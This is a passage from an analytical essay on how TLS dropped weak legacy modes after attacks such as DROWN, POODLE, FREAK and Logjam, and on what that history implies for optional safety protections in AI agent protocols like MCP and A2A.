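By repeating these steps, the attacker recovers the original secret. A typical attack required recordings of about 1,000 TLS connections and 40,000 connections to the SSL 2.0 server. The attacker could expect to decrypt one of the recorded connections. Aviram and colleagues carried out the attack in under eight hours with $440 worth of rented computers. A single decrypted connection can be enough, since it may contain a password or login cookie.

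The DROWN researchers scanned the internet in January and February 2016 to find out how many servers were vulnerable. They found that 17% of HTTPS servers supported SSL 2.0, but 33% were vulnerable, because many servers that did not support it shared a key with one that did. Among servers with certificates that browsers trust, 22% were vulnerable. The researchers wrote on their website, DROWN Attack, that browsers could do nothing practical to protect users and that only server operators could act.

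Mail servers were a large part of the problem, since 28% of those on the standard port for mail delivery supported SSL 2.0. Their administrators thought even bad encryption was better than the plain text the servers would otherwise fall back to. Aviram and colleagues told a security conference that, before DROWN, people commonly thought leaving SSL 2.0 on was fine, especially for email.

Some administrators had tried to turn SSL 2.0 off. In 2010 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, removed the SSL 2.0 cipher suites from the list that servers offer by default, but left the protocol's code in place. Because of a bug, a client could still choose a suite that the server hadn't offered, even one that the administrator had explicitly disabled. Older bugs in the same code, some dating from 1998 or earlier, allowed a much faster version of the attack, which took less than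 a minute on an ordinary computer and worked against 26% of HTTPS servers. This version was quick enough to use on a live connection. It is also a downgrade attack, because it could push a browser onto RSA key exchange when the server preferred a better method.

When the DROWN attack was disclosed, researchers had known for about twenty years that SSL 2.0 was broken, and the IETF had prohibited it in 2011. OpenSSL's developers then made it impossible to configure a server to be vulnerable to the attack. Microsoft had already disabled SSL 2.0 in all supported versions of its web server.

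### What TLS 1.3 removed

Aviram and colleagues observed that vendors usually dropped compatibility with obsolete technology only after an attack on it had become practical, and they urged developers to remove such technology before then. They cited TLS 1.3, then still a draft, as a sign of progress because its designers had removed many options.

Rescorla lists the main changes. The designers removed static RSA key exchange, which DROWN depends on and which lets anyone who later obtains the server's private key decrypt all the traffic they have recorded. They also removed every cipher they considered outdated. The remaining ciphers encrypt and authenticate data together, which eliminates the order of steps that made POODLE possible. The designers removed compression too, because the length of compressed data can reveal something about its contents.

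TLS 1.3 also forbids renegotiation, in which the parties run a second handshake inside an existing connection to change its terms. It requires servers to choose their parameters for Diffie-Hellman, the other main method of agreeing on a key, from a fixed set instead of making up their own. In the 1990s, Wagner and Schneier had similarly advised clients to accept only parameters from a public list of safe values.

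*Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026), a paper on controlling outgoing TLS connections, concludes that fewer configurable parameters leave attackers less to exploit. Having fewer parameters also makes some mistakes impossible, since an administrator can't leave a cipher enabled if the software doesn't include it.

The designers made two concessions to old equipment, neither of which brings back a weak mode. Clients now list the versions they support in a new part of the first message, because some servers still mishandled the old version field. The message that Wagner and Schneier's attacker deleted no longer has any function in TLS 1.3, but products may still send it for compatibility with firewalls and similar devices that check for it.

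Removing an option from a new version of a protocol doesn't remove it from products that also support older versions. Aviram and colleagues cite earlier work by Tibor Jager and others, who found that a DROWN-like attack could affect even the draft of TLS 1.3 if a server used the same certificate for an older version with RSA key exchange. A server that accepts both versions may therefore keep some of the risk that the designers of TLS 1.3 meant to eliminate.

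The IETF has since restricted the older versions of TLS. The 2018 text of the TLS 1.3 standard did not forbid products from negotiating TLS 1.0 or 1.1, but the current text does. TLS 1.2 remains available, but *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) deprecates RSA key exchange there too, as well as the older form of Diffie-Hellman. The IETF published the final version of that document in July 2026, ten years after DROWN.

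Another 2026 document from the IETF requires new protocols that use TLS to mandate TLS 1.3. It makes an exception for DTLS, a variant for connections that may lose messages, because DTLS 1.3 is not yet widely available. In this case the IETF made the strong mode mandatory only where enough products already supported it.

### Old versions still in use

Most popular sites now use TLS 1.3. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found it on 576,464 sites, compared with 70,395 for TLS 1.2 and 106 for TLS 1.0. These counts seem to record the version each site negotiated with an up-to-date client. A site that chose TLS 1.3 but still accepts TLS 1.0 from old clients would count under TLS 1.3, so the figures give little information about which weak modes are still available. *Thou Shall Not Pass* cites a different survey, in which 75.3% of websites supported TLS 1.3, and attributes the lag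 in adoption mainly to operating systems that no longer receive updates.

SSL 2.0 is also still around. Kopriva (2023) reported more than 460,000 web servers that supported it in June 2023. SANS Internet Storm Center's *SSL 2.0 turns 30 this Sunday* reported more than 422,000 in February 2025. That is far below the six million in 2016, though the surveys used different methods, and the decline seems to have slowed. Many of these servers are probably old devices that nobody maintains, so a new standard will not change them.

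In 2021 the SANS Internet Storm Center argued that continued support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1 was hardly a big problem, because most browsers wouldn't use those versions unless configured to. Qualys had complained about the same argument for SSL 2.0 five years earlier. The argument could well be right for TLS 1.0 and 1.1, which are much better protocols than SSL 2.0. But DROWN showed that a server's support for an old protocol can be dangerous even when browsers don't use it, because an attacker can connect to the server directly.

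### Would removal have prevented these failures?

In all three cases a weak mode was still available, and removing it would have stopped the attack. The cases differ in what else went wrong and in whether another fix would have worked.

| Case | Weak mode | How the attacker reached it | Role of faulty software | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL 2.0 rollback | Cipher suites with 40-bit keys | By editing an unprotected list | None | Protect the list |
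| POODLE | SSL 3.0 | By making newer handshakes fail, so that the browser retried | Faulty servers were the reason for the retries | Stop retrying, or let servers refuse unnecessary retries |
| DROWN | SSL 2.0, on any server with the same key | By connecting to that server directly | Bugs made the attack faster and left SSL 2.0 available where administrators had disabled it | Use separate keys, which helps only in part |

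The SSL 2.0 rollback is the weakest evidence for removing weak modes. SSL 3.0 kept the 40-bit suites and still stopped the attack, so the decisive fault was the unprotected negotiation. Supporters of removal can reply that SSL 3.0's designers didn't fully protect the negotiation at the first attempt, and that strong encryption blocked one of the resulting attacks. A mistake in the negotiation does less harm if a product has no weak modes. This is a good argument for limiting the damage from mistakes, but it doesn't show that secure negotiation can't work.

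Browsers and servers share the blame for POODLE more evenly. The browsers' retries bypassed the handshake's protection, but browsers would not have needed to retry if servers had followed the standard. Removing SSL 3.0 was still the safest remedy because it worked regardless of why the browser had fallen back.

Some TLS servers remained vulnerable even with SSL 3.0 switched off, because they did not check the padding. TLS specifies every byte of the padding, but Langley pointed out in December 2014 that correct TLS padding is also valid under SSL 3.0's looser rules. Developers could therefore reuse their SSL 3.0 code for TLS, and it would appear to work without this check. A stricter rule helps only if the software enforces it, and ordinary use may not reveal that it doesn't.

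The fallback rule for MCP's dual-era clients is much like the browsers' retries. In both cases, the client treats a failure as evidence that the other party is old, and then accepts older rules. A network attacker would find MCP's fallback harder to exploit than the browsers', because remote MCP connections normally run inside TLS, which protects the server's responses.

DROWN is the strongest case for removing old protocol versions. Transcript binding could not have helped, since nobody tampered with the victims' negotiation. A separate key for each version would have helped against an attacker who only recorded traffic. But there was no widely supported way to tie a certificate to one version, so an active attacker could have used any certificate with a matching name. The OpenSSL bugs also show why deleting a mode is safer than disabling it. Administrators who had disabled SSL 2.0 were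 relying on code that few people used or tested, and deleting that code in 2010 would have removed the bugs too.

Removing a weak mode can also backfire if a product still allows communication with no protection. A mail server that drops its old encryption but still falls back to plain text will send some messages in plain text that the old encryption would have protected weakly. The position therefore calls for both removing the weak mode and requiring the strong one. In MCP, a developer could likewise drop every old revision and still connect to servers that have no authorization.

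## Weak options kept by law: export-grade cryptography

Export-grade cipher suites were weak from the start because US law required it, whereas SSL 2.0 and 3.0 had unintended flaws that researchers found later. The government relaxed the law in 2000, but many servers still accepted export-grade suites in 2015, when researchers published two attacks that exploited them, FREAK and Logjam. The attacks also put Americans at risk, although the law had never stopped them from using strong encryption at home.

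### The US export rules

In the 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption at home but had to weaken the products they sold abroad. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *NSA in P/poly* that the keys used for key exchange could be at most 512 bits long. SSL's weak suites encrypted the data itself with 40-bit keys.

The two limits measure different things. A 512-bit RSA key contains a number of about 155 digits that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who factors it into those primes can work out the private key. Factoring is much faster than trying every possible key, which is how an attacker would break a 40-bit encryption key, so an RSA key has to be far longer to be equally strong.

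According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), 512-bit RSA was meant to be strong enough for everyday use but weak enough for the US government to break. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), the paper by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues that introduced Logjam, similarly describes 512-bit Diffie-Hellman as a compromise that only the National Security Agency (NSA) was supposed to be able to break. Officials justified restricting encryption largely on military and law enforcement grounds, since strong encryption would also protect the messages of foreign armies and criminals.

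SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included export suites alongside strong ones, so a company could run one server for customers at home and abroad. A browser sold abroad would offer export suites, a domestic browser would offer strong ones, and the server would pick from the list it received.

With an export RSA suite, the server could not use the strong key in its certificate for key exchange, so it generated a temporary key of at most 512 bits, signed it with the strong key, and sent it to the client in an extra message. Servers that supported Diffie-Hellman often had two sets of parameters, one for ordinary connections and a 512-bit set for export.

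### The IETF's objection

In RFC 1984, a joint statement from July 1996, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which oversee the internet's architecture and standards, opposed export controls, limits on key length, bans on encryption, and key escrow (IAB and IESG, 1996). Under key escrow, a government or another third party holds users' private keys.

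They argued against short keys mainly because if one country could break a system, so could other countries, large corporations and even criminal enterprises. The keys would also get weaker as computers became faster, while some conversations needed to stay secret for years. They doubted that export controls could contain encryption, because many algorithms were public and any hobbyist could program a PC to use them. In their view, the restrictions had little to do with military security and gave law enforcement "only a marginal or illusory benefit".

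The IAB and IESG had an interest in the outcome because they wanted online commerce to grow, and their statement, RFC 1984, contains no data, but they were right about key length. In 1998 the IAB criticised new limits on encryption software under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, in its *1998 Statements on Cryptography*. In September 2015, during a new debate about key escrow, the IESG made RFC 1984 a Best Current Practice, a more authoritative status. Its announcement, *Document Action*, noted that the principles had held up well for nearly two decades.

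### FREAK

After the US relaxed its rules in 2000, the designers of TLS 1.1 deprecated the export suites, and the main browsers eventually stopped offering them. Many servers still accepted them, which seemed harmless, as did leaving SSL 2.0 enabled.

In *A Messy State of the Union*, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) showed that an attacker could ask on the browser's behalf. The attack, FREAK, worked like this:

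1. The browser offers ordinary RSA key exchange. The attacker changes the offer to export RSA and passes it to the server.
2. The server chooses export RSA. The attacker changes the reply so that the browser thinks the server chose ordinary RSA.
3. The server sends its certificate, followed by its temporary 512-bit key and a signature on that key.
4. The browser should now end the handshake, because ordinary RSA has no such extra message. A faulty browser instead accepts the message and uses the 512-bit key in place of the strong one from the certificate.
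5. The attacker, who has factored the 512-bit key, decrypts the secret that the browser sends. With that secret, the attacker can also forge the transcript check at the end.

The fault in step 4 came from how developers combined the different kinds of handshake. The TLS standard set out the order of messages for each kind but left developers to write a single program that handled them all. To reuse code, some developers treated a message as optional when one kind of handshake required it and another forbade it. Beurdouche and colleagues tested eight TLS libraries, the software that other programs use for TLS, by sending them messages in the wrong order, and found serious flaws of this general type in six.

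The FREAK bug was in OpenSSL and Apple's and Microsoft's libraries, so it affected most mobile browsers and most desktop browsers. On a test page that researchers set up after the disclosure, 18% of 1.2 million page loads came from vulnerable clients. David Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography*, warns that this sample was biased and counted some people more than once.

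FREAK also required a server that accepted export RSA. Beurdouche and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 25% of HTTPS servers did. Adrian puts the share at 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates on 3 March 2015. The certificate company DigiCert (2015) reported that 9.5% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable on 6 March.

These figures differ partly because they count different things. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) notes that most of the vulnerable sites with trusted certificates seemed to belong to content delivery networks such as Akamai, which host copies of other companies' websites on many machines. A few large operators may therefore account for much of the 36.7%. The NSA and White House websites were also vulnerable.

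The first public factoring of a 512-bit RSA key, in 1999, took a large academic team seven months. In 2015 Nadia Heninger factored the export keys of several prominent sites within hours on rented Amazon computers. Adrian puts the price at about $100 per key. Goodin (2015) reported in *Breaking 512-bit RSA with Amazon EC2 is a cinch* that by October the price had dropped to $75, and that even novices could follow a published method to factor a key in four hours.

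Even four hours of factoring is too long to keep a browser waiting. But generating RSA keys takes a fair amount of computing, so many servers created one export key and reused it until they restarted, often days later. An attacker could factor that key in advance and use it until the server restarted.

### Logjam

The Logjam attack, which researchers made public in May 2015, targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange. In Diffie-Hellman, the server chooses a large public prime p and a public number g. It then picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p, the remainder after dividing g^b by p. The client picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p. Both can then compute g^(ab) mod p, from which they derive their keys.

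An eavesdropper sees p, g and the two remainders, but needs a or b to compute the shared value. Recovering either from its remainder is called computing a discrete logarithm, which takes impractically long if p is large enough.

The export version worked the same way except that p could have at most 512 bits. Because the server signed p, g and its remainder but not the choice of cipher suite, the attacker could alter the offer and the reply as in FREAK. The client then received a valid signature on a 512-bit prime and could not tell that the prime was for an export connection. Before Logjam, Chrome, Firefox, Internet Explorer and Opera all accepted 512-bit primes, and Safari accepted primes as short as 16 bits.

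The attacker still had to compute a discrete logarithm before the client gave up. This was feasible because the best algorithm, the number field sieve, does most of its work on p alone. Adrian and colleagues ran it on the most common 512-bit primes:

| Stage | What it does | Depends on | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial selection | Sets up the calculation for the prime | p only | About 3 hours |
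| Sieving | Collects millions of equations that relate the logarithms of small numbers | p only | 15 hours |
| Linear algebra | Solves the equations to produce a database of logarithms | p only | 120 hours |
| Descent | Uses the database to find the secret number for one connection | p and that connection | 70 seconds (median) |

The first three stages took about a week per prime, using 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores for the first two and a smaller cluster for the third. In an updated version of the paper, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019) put the total at about two days with newer software and hardware.

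In theory, the time for these three stages grows roughly as exp(1.923 × (ln p)^(1/3) × (ln ln p)^(2/3)). The time for the descent follows the same formula with 1.232 in place of 1.923. Because this constant is in the exponent, the descent is far quicker than the preparation.

Attackers could reuse the week's work against many servers because so many used the same primes. Of the popular sites that supported export Diffie-Hellman, 82% used one 512-bit prime and another 10% used a second. Anyone who had done the preparation for both primes could attack connections to nearly all these sites, taking about 70 seconds per connection.

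In March 2015, 8.4% of the HTTPS sites among the top million domains supported export Diffie-Hellman. Among all servers with trusted certificates, the paper gives 3.4% in one place and 4.9% in another. Among servers on the standard port for mail delivery, the share was 14.8%.

Seventy seconds was longer than most browsers would wait, but some programs had no time limit, and the researchers could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely. Some browsers also sent data before the handshake finished, so an attacker could record it and decrypt it later.

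Some of the danger came from servers sharing the same primes, which the export rules did not require. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a government had the resources to prepare for an attack on a 1024-bit prime, a length then common on ordinary connections. Preparing for the most common 1024-bit prime would let it decrypt traffic to 18% of popular HTTPS sites without interfering in any handshake. The export limit kept primes short enough for a university team to carry out the same kind of attack.

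### A software flaw and a protocol flaw

FREAK and Logjam both trick a client into accepting a key it never asked for, but they exploit different mistakes.

| | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | RSA | Diffie-Hellman |
| Why the client accepts the weak key | Its software accepts a message that the standard forbids at that point | The message is valid, and the signature does not show which suite the server chose |
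| Attacker's work | Hours for each server's key | A week for each prime, then about 70 seconds per connection |
| Clients at risk | Those with the bug | Those that accept 512-bit primes |
| Remedy for clients | Fix the bug | Reject short primes |

A client that followed the TLS standard correctly was safe from FREAK but not from Logjam, because the standard let the server choose its own prime and did not make the signature cover the cipher suite. Browser developers had to go beyond the standard and set a minimum length for the prime. Most moved to 1024 bits, and Chrome later dropped finite-field Diffie-Hellman.

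The protocol had some part in FREAK too, since signing the name of the cipher suite would have prevented both attacks, as Adrian and colleagues point out. The standard also left developers to work out how to combine the handshakes, which led to the FREAK bug. In a later version of their paper, Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) attribute Logjam both to an ambiguity in the protocol and to clients' widespread acceptance of weak parameters.

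FREAK is more relevant than Logjam to anyone deciding whether to keep an old option, because its victims' browsers no longer offered export suites but still contained the code for them. Logjam is a design flaw, so it matters more to people who write standards.

### Why the weak tier lasted

The export suites gave foreign customers weaker protection, and they outlasted the rules that created them by about fifteen years. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who worked on both attacks, drew the lesson that "Obsolete crypto can bite you decades later". The suites had some use after 2000 because people kept old browsers for a while, but that can hardly explain why so many servers still accepted them in 2015.

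Export cipher suites probably stayed on servers because operators had little reason to remove them. The suites took almost no effort to keep and seemed safe, and removing them might have cut off a customer with old software. Some developers even updated the suites. The most common export prime first appeared in a 2005 version of the Apache web server, five years after the government relaxed the export rules. About 564,000 servers with trusted certificates still used it in 2015.

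Support for export RSA among servers with trusted certificates fell from 36.7% to 6.5% within a week of FREAK's disclosure, and to 1.8% a year later, according to Adrian. Large hosting companies such as Akamai probably account for much of the first drop. The speed of the decline suggests that few operators still needed export RSA.

The weak tier affected people it wasn't intended for because both tiers used the same servers, certificates and code. In the Logjam attack, the server signed the weak parameters with the same key it used to sign the strong ones. Weak parameters also ended up in ordinary connections by mistake. Until April 2015, the FBI's website used a default 512-bit prime for ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and the researchers decrypted their own test connections to it without a downgrade attack.

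The history of export-grade cryptography is a good argument against keeping a weak tier on the same servers as a strong one, especially without a date for removing it, but it doesn't show that every protection must be compulsory. The IAB and IESG wanted all internet users to have access to strong encryption, but they didn't ask for everyone to be required to use it. Schiller's later account shows that the IETF still let users turn security features off.

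### Tiers in agent protocols

The argument applies best to compatibility tiers, such as MCP's fallback to older revisions and A2A's support for version 0.3. Developers may well keep these after most of the older products are gone. FREAK suggests that deleting an old mode's code, as OpenSSL did with SSL 2.0, is safer than only ceasing to offer the mode, because a bug can still bring the code back into use.

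Customer tiers are a harder case. Suppose a vendor normally asks users to confirm an agent's purchases but lets business customers switch this off for overnight jobs. The customers have a good reason, and it may not go away. As with export suites, the risk to everyone else depends on what the tiers share. If only one setting on a shared server separates them, a mistake could remove confirmation for people who wanted it. Separate servers and login credentials would make that less likely.

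Neither MCP nor A2A has regional tiers, but different national laws could lead vendors to create them. The IAB and IESG warned that a company subject to conflicting encryption rules might have to use a weak system everywhere. Export rules set a maximum strength, but a law on agent safety would more likely set a minimum. A vendor facing two minimums can meet the stricter one everywhere, so it would create a weaker tier only to save money or effort. Laws could still conflict, for example if one country required a full record of an agent's actions and another restricted the storage of personal data.

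The analogy is weakest in the purpose and effect of the weaker option. Governments wanted export suites to be breakable, and by 2015 anyone with about $100 could factor a 512-bit RSA key. Leaving out a safety feature is usually not meant to create a weakness, and it may not matter. An agent that looks up the weather without user confirmation does little harm, but one that transfers money without it could do a lot. Every server that accepted export RSA had the same weakness, whereas agents without user confirmation vary in risk, so their number is a poor measure of danger.

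Missing security features are closer to the export case. An MCP server that doesn't check that a token is meant for it has the same weakness whatever the server is used for, though the damage depends on what the token gives access to.

Missing safety constraints are also harder to find than export cipher suites. A server reveals which suites it accepts, so researchers could scan the whole internet for export suites, and operators could test their own machines the same way. An MCP server cannot detect whether an application asks the user for confirmation, so no comparable scan could show how many applications skip that step.

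## The case for optional protections

The main argument for optional protections is that a strict rule can leave people less protected than a lenient one, because operators who can't meet the strict rule turn the protection off. Supporters also doubt that one rule can suit every deployment, or that anyone knows enough about AI agents yet to write a good one. They can make these arguments without defending weak tiers like export-grade encryption.

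### Some protection instead of none

*Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014), which the IETF published as the consensus of its community, made the first argument about encryption. Under older security protocols, two parties either got full protection, including proof of identity, or could not communicate at all. When users had trouble connecting, operators often disabled the protocol, and everything then went out in plain text.

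Encryption alone stops a passive attacker, who only reads traffic. To stop an active attacker, who can alter messages or impersonate a party, the client must also authenticate the server, meaning check its identity. In 2014, no standard way of doing this worked across the whole internet. Certificates took money and effort, site owners forgot to renew them, and users learned to ignore the warnings. Protocols that required authentication therefore left most traffic unencrypted, which made mass surveillance easy.

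Opportunistic security starts from plain text and adds whatever protection both parties can manage. A connection may end up encrypted and authenticated, encrypted only, or in plain text. Spies can then no longer just collect everything and have to pick targets or interfere with connections. People are more likely to notice large-scale interference.

Dukhovni attaches several conditions:

- An explicit policy takes precedence. If an administrator or application requires authenticated encryption, the program must not settle for less. Some data is too sensitive for the opportunistic approach.
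- The program uses the best protection that each counterpart supports, and resorts to plain text or broken algorithms only with those that seem incapable of anything better.
- The program must not present unauthenticated encryption to users, or record it in logs, as if it were authenticated.
- If the program has learned in a way that resists tampering that a counterpart supports authentication, it should insist on it. It might have a key saved from an earlier connection, for example, or a manual setting.

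Designers can also raise the minimum later. Once nearly everyone supports encryption, a protocol can require it and leave only authentication to chance.

By these standards, a mail server may send in plain text after STARTTLS fails, because the cause is usually an incompatibility. But Dukhovni criticises servers that switch to plain text when they can't verify the other server's certificate, because they could have kept the encryption.

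MCP's issuer check is opportunistic in the same way, and its maintainers also plan to raise the minimum later.

An active attacker can often force parties using opportunistic security into plain text. Dukhovni accepts this because the aim is only to stop passive attackers. DROWN showed that mail servers that kept SSL 2.0 on the same reasoning also put other people's web traffic at risk, which is harder to accept. *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015) allowed weak algorithms for opportunistic use only if they did not make downgrade attacks easier. Even that condition might not have ruled out SSL 2.0, since the basic DROWN attack involves no downgrade.

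The argument also depends on unprotected communication being better than none. This is usually true of email, but much less often of payments. If an agent and a payment service can't agree on a spending cap, the user may well prefer that the agent not pay. Dukhovni's first condition would let the user set a policy that requires the cap, but only if the application has such a setting and the user knows about it. Opportunistic security therefore suits signatures on agent cards better than it suits limits on irreversible actions.

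### Local tools and public servers

MCP's login flow needs a browser, an authorization server and access tokens, which makes sense for a public server that holds many people's records. Requiring it for a tool that searches files on the user's own computer would add little security and give the developer more to build and maintain. The AI application starts such a tool itself and exchanges text with it directly, so strangers on the internet have no connection to attack. A malicious program already running in the user's account could probably read the same files without the tool.

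This is probably why MCP launched without an authorization scheme. According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website, MCP's designers had in mind a single application, such as Claude Desktop, and a local process. In early deployments, authorization was often an afterthought, and many local servers had none.

A simple protocol is easier to adopt, but it is hard to establish that MCP spread because it had few requirements. Most of the growth in downloads came in the year to November 2026, when MCP already had an optional authorization scheme. Weak central control even kept some organisations from adopting MCP. According to Jaiswal, they needed their IT departments to control which servers employees connected to. The maintainers responded with an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which lets administrators grant access through the company's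 own login system.

Differences between deployments justify different rules, but a standard can provide them by making its requirements conditional. MCP already treats local servers and HTTP servers differently. The maintainers could require authorization for HTTP servers that hold private data, and exempt local tools and public weather services. They would have to define "private data", which would be difficult, but operators already have to decide what counts as private without a definition.

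Schiller's warning about protected networks also seems to apply to local tools, which don't always stay local. Within two years of MCP's release, organisations were running its servers across several cloud regions.

The argument from local use also applies mainly to logins. A login keeps strangers out, whereas user confirmation guards against mistakes by an agent that already has access. A local tool that can delete files may need confirmation more than a public server that reports the weather.

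### A small core with extensions

In announcing the July 2026 release candidate, the Model Context Protocol maintainers explain why they want new features to start as extensions. A feature can stabilise as an extension "before, if ever, moving into the specification". Each extension has its own maintainers and version numbers, so it can change without a new version of the whole protocol. Jaiswal describes the philosophy as "pay-as-you-go" complexity. For example, a server needs to keep track of earlier requests only if it uses a feature that depends on them.

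The maintainers learned this partly from the Tasks feature, which lets a server work on a long job while the client checks back for the result. They added an experimental version to the core in November 2025. Once people used it in production, it needed so much redesign that the maintainers moved it to an extension. They also removed the command for listing tasks, because without sessions there was no safe way to limit which tasks it listed. Developers who had built on the old version had to change their code.

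Another core feature, sampling, let a server send requests to the client's language model. Jaiswal reports that it blurred the trust boundary between client and server and made servers' security harder to assess. The maintainers have deprecated sampling, but under their new policy they must wait at least twelve months to remove it, so a mistake in the core lasts longer than one in an extension.

This is a good reason to keep most features out of the core, but a weaker reason to keep out protections. A client without the Tasks extension may have to wait for a result, whereas one without a spending-cap extension may spend too much. A small core can also be strict. In the July 2026 revision, for example, the maintainers turned one recommendation into a requirement. A server may now ask the user a question only while processing a request from the client, so that users never get a prompt "out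 of nowhere".

Putting protections in the core has another advantage. The maintainers now require conformance tests to cover a proposed change to the core standard before it becomes final, and they use the same tests to score the official software kits. Developers could therefore see which kits had implemented a protection that the core required. The tests would be less useful for user confirmation, because they can check that an application shows a prompt but not that anyone reads it.

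### Replacing algorithms

Cryptographic algorithms get weaker as computers get faster and researchers find better attacks. Housley therefore advises designers to assume that every algorithm will eventually become obsolete. A protocol has algorithm agility if its users can easily move from one set of algorithms to another. A typical change works like this:

1. The protocol identifies the algorithm in use, so products can recognise a new one when it arrives.
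2. The standard's authors make a strong new algorithm mandatory to implement, ideally in a separate document that they can update without changing the protocol itself.
3. Developers add the new algorithm, and measure how many products still depend on the old one.
4. Operators start refusing the old algorithm once the new one is widespread, or sooner if the old one is badly broken.

The first Wi-Fi standard lacked agility. It had only one encryption method, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), and its designers built many other details around WEP. When WEP turned out to be weak, specifying and deploying a replacement took a very large effort. Even the straightforward move from SHA-1 to SHA-256, both widely used algorithms, took more than five years from specification to widespread use. The Columbia University computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2016) wrote in slides on the subject, "You can't flash-cut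 the Internet." Not everyone can switch at once, so products have to support both the old and new algorithms for a while.

Housley also warns against offering too many choices. A deployed algorithm is hard to remove because someone may still need it, so weak ones stay in use far too long. Even skilled administrators can struggle to configure a long list correctly. Bugs also go unnoticed in rarely used code, as they did in OpenSSL's SSL 2.0 code. Housley recommends measuring which algorithms people actually use and removing the others. Bellovin considers agility mandatory but notes that it introduces new kinds of failure, including downgrade attacks. He expects most organisations to get it wrong.

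Some engineers would go further and stop negotiating algorithms separately. Langley (ImperialViolet, 2016) observed that designers had added extension points inside TLS extensions, but bugs had "rusted them solid". He advised designers to "have one joint and keep it well oiled". The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda agrees, and would have each protocol version fix its algorithms instead of offering a choice.

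Housley acknowledges that supporting only one algorithm makes a protocol simpler and spares administrators from choosing. But if that algorithm breaks, nobody is safe until developers specify, build and deploy a new version. Ideally, he would have every product include two unrelated sets of algorithms, so that the second is ready if the first fails. Operators would have to use both regularly, or the second might not work when they needed it.

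### The December 2026 warnings

The need to change algorithms quickly became a practical concern in December 2026. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but wanted government and industry to upgrade quickly. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models.

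The two companies did not name the algorithms. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from a list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance that the problem was in 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used to agree on keys and sign messages. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already favoured other algorithms.

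The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rely on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Organisations were already moving to these standards, but they now have much less time. An executive order earlier in 2026 brought the deadline for US federal systems forward from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in urging everyone to move as soon as possible.

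The new algorithms may not last forever either. Otto reports that Anthropic had published a separate result that week about the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. The result gives attackers no practical method, and Valsorda called it completely theoretical, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. Hurst argues that organisations should make sure they can change algorithms again without an outage. Before buying a device, for instance, they could ask the vendor to show how to change the algorithm that checks its software updates. If that would require replacing the circuit board, they can still choose a different device.

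All this is strong evidence that algorithms should be replaceable, but it does not show that protection should be optional. A standard can require encryption permanently and still let the algorithms change. In TLS 1.3, for example, the parties can choose among several ciphers, all of which encrypt and authenticate the data.

A change of algorithm also has to end with the removal of the old one. If an attacker learns to forge signatures made with the old algorithm, a browser that trusts both old and new signatures is still at risk. Hurst and Valsorda both point out that adding a secure root of trust, such as a new certificate authority's key, does not protect a client that still trusts a vulnerable one. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to find and remove several unapproved methods. Those who want agility and those who want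 to remove weak modes agree that old algorithms have to be removed.

A2A's maintainers could take the same approach by requiring a signature on every agent card while letting the signing algorithms change. The approach might also work for safety constraints. For example, a message format for user approval could carry a version number, so that developers could replace the format without making approval optional.

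### Rules written too early

Uncertainty about agents is a better argument for waiting than the need to replace algorithms. *Agentic AI communications*, an IETF blog post from January 2026, gives the personal views of a participant in the IETF's early discussions. At the time, people were still working out which parts of agent communication needed standards. The participant saw a need for standards between agents, and between agents and tools, because these often belong to different organisations, but less need for them between people and their agents, since each agent handles that in its own way.

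The blog post listed open questions relevant to safety constraints, such as how to control an agent's permissions when it holds a user's credentials and how to keep people involved. The author also wondered whether standardisation would cause prompt fatigue, in which users see so many requests that they stop paying attention. If so, requiring confirmation for every tool call could make people less careful. The author did not object to all confirmation, though, and assumed that a user would confirm a payment for a restaurant booking.

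MCP's history shows that early requirements can cause problems later. The compulsory handshake suited a local process but not servers spread over many machines, and the maintainers had to break compatibility to remove it. They recommended Dynamic Client Registration for only eight months, but if it had been a MUST rather than a SHOULD, more products would probably depend on it now. Similarly, a confirmation step made mandatory in 2024 might have relied on someone sitting at a desktop computer, which would not have suited agents that work overnight.

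Standards bodies have options between a permanent rule and no rule. Housley describes labels for algorithms whose status is likely to change. SHOULD+ means an algorithm will probably become a MUST, and MUST- means it will probably stop being one. A similar label on user confirmation would give developers time to prepare. A standard can also require a result and leave the details open, as MCP does with rate limits, though a very high limit satisfies that rule while protecting almost nobody.

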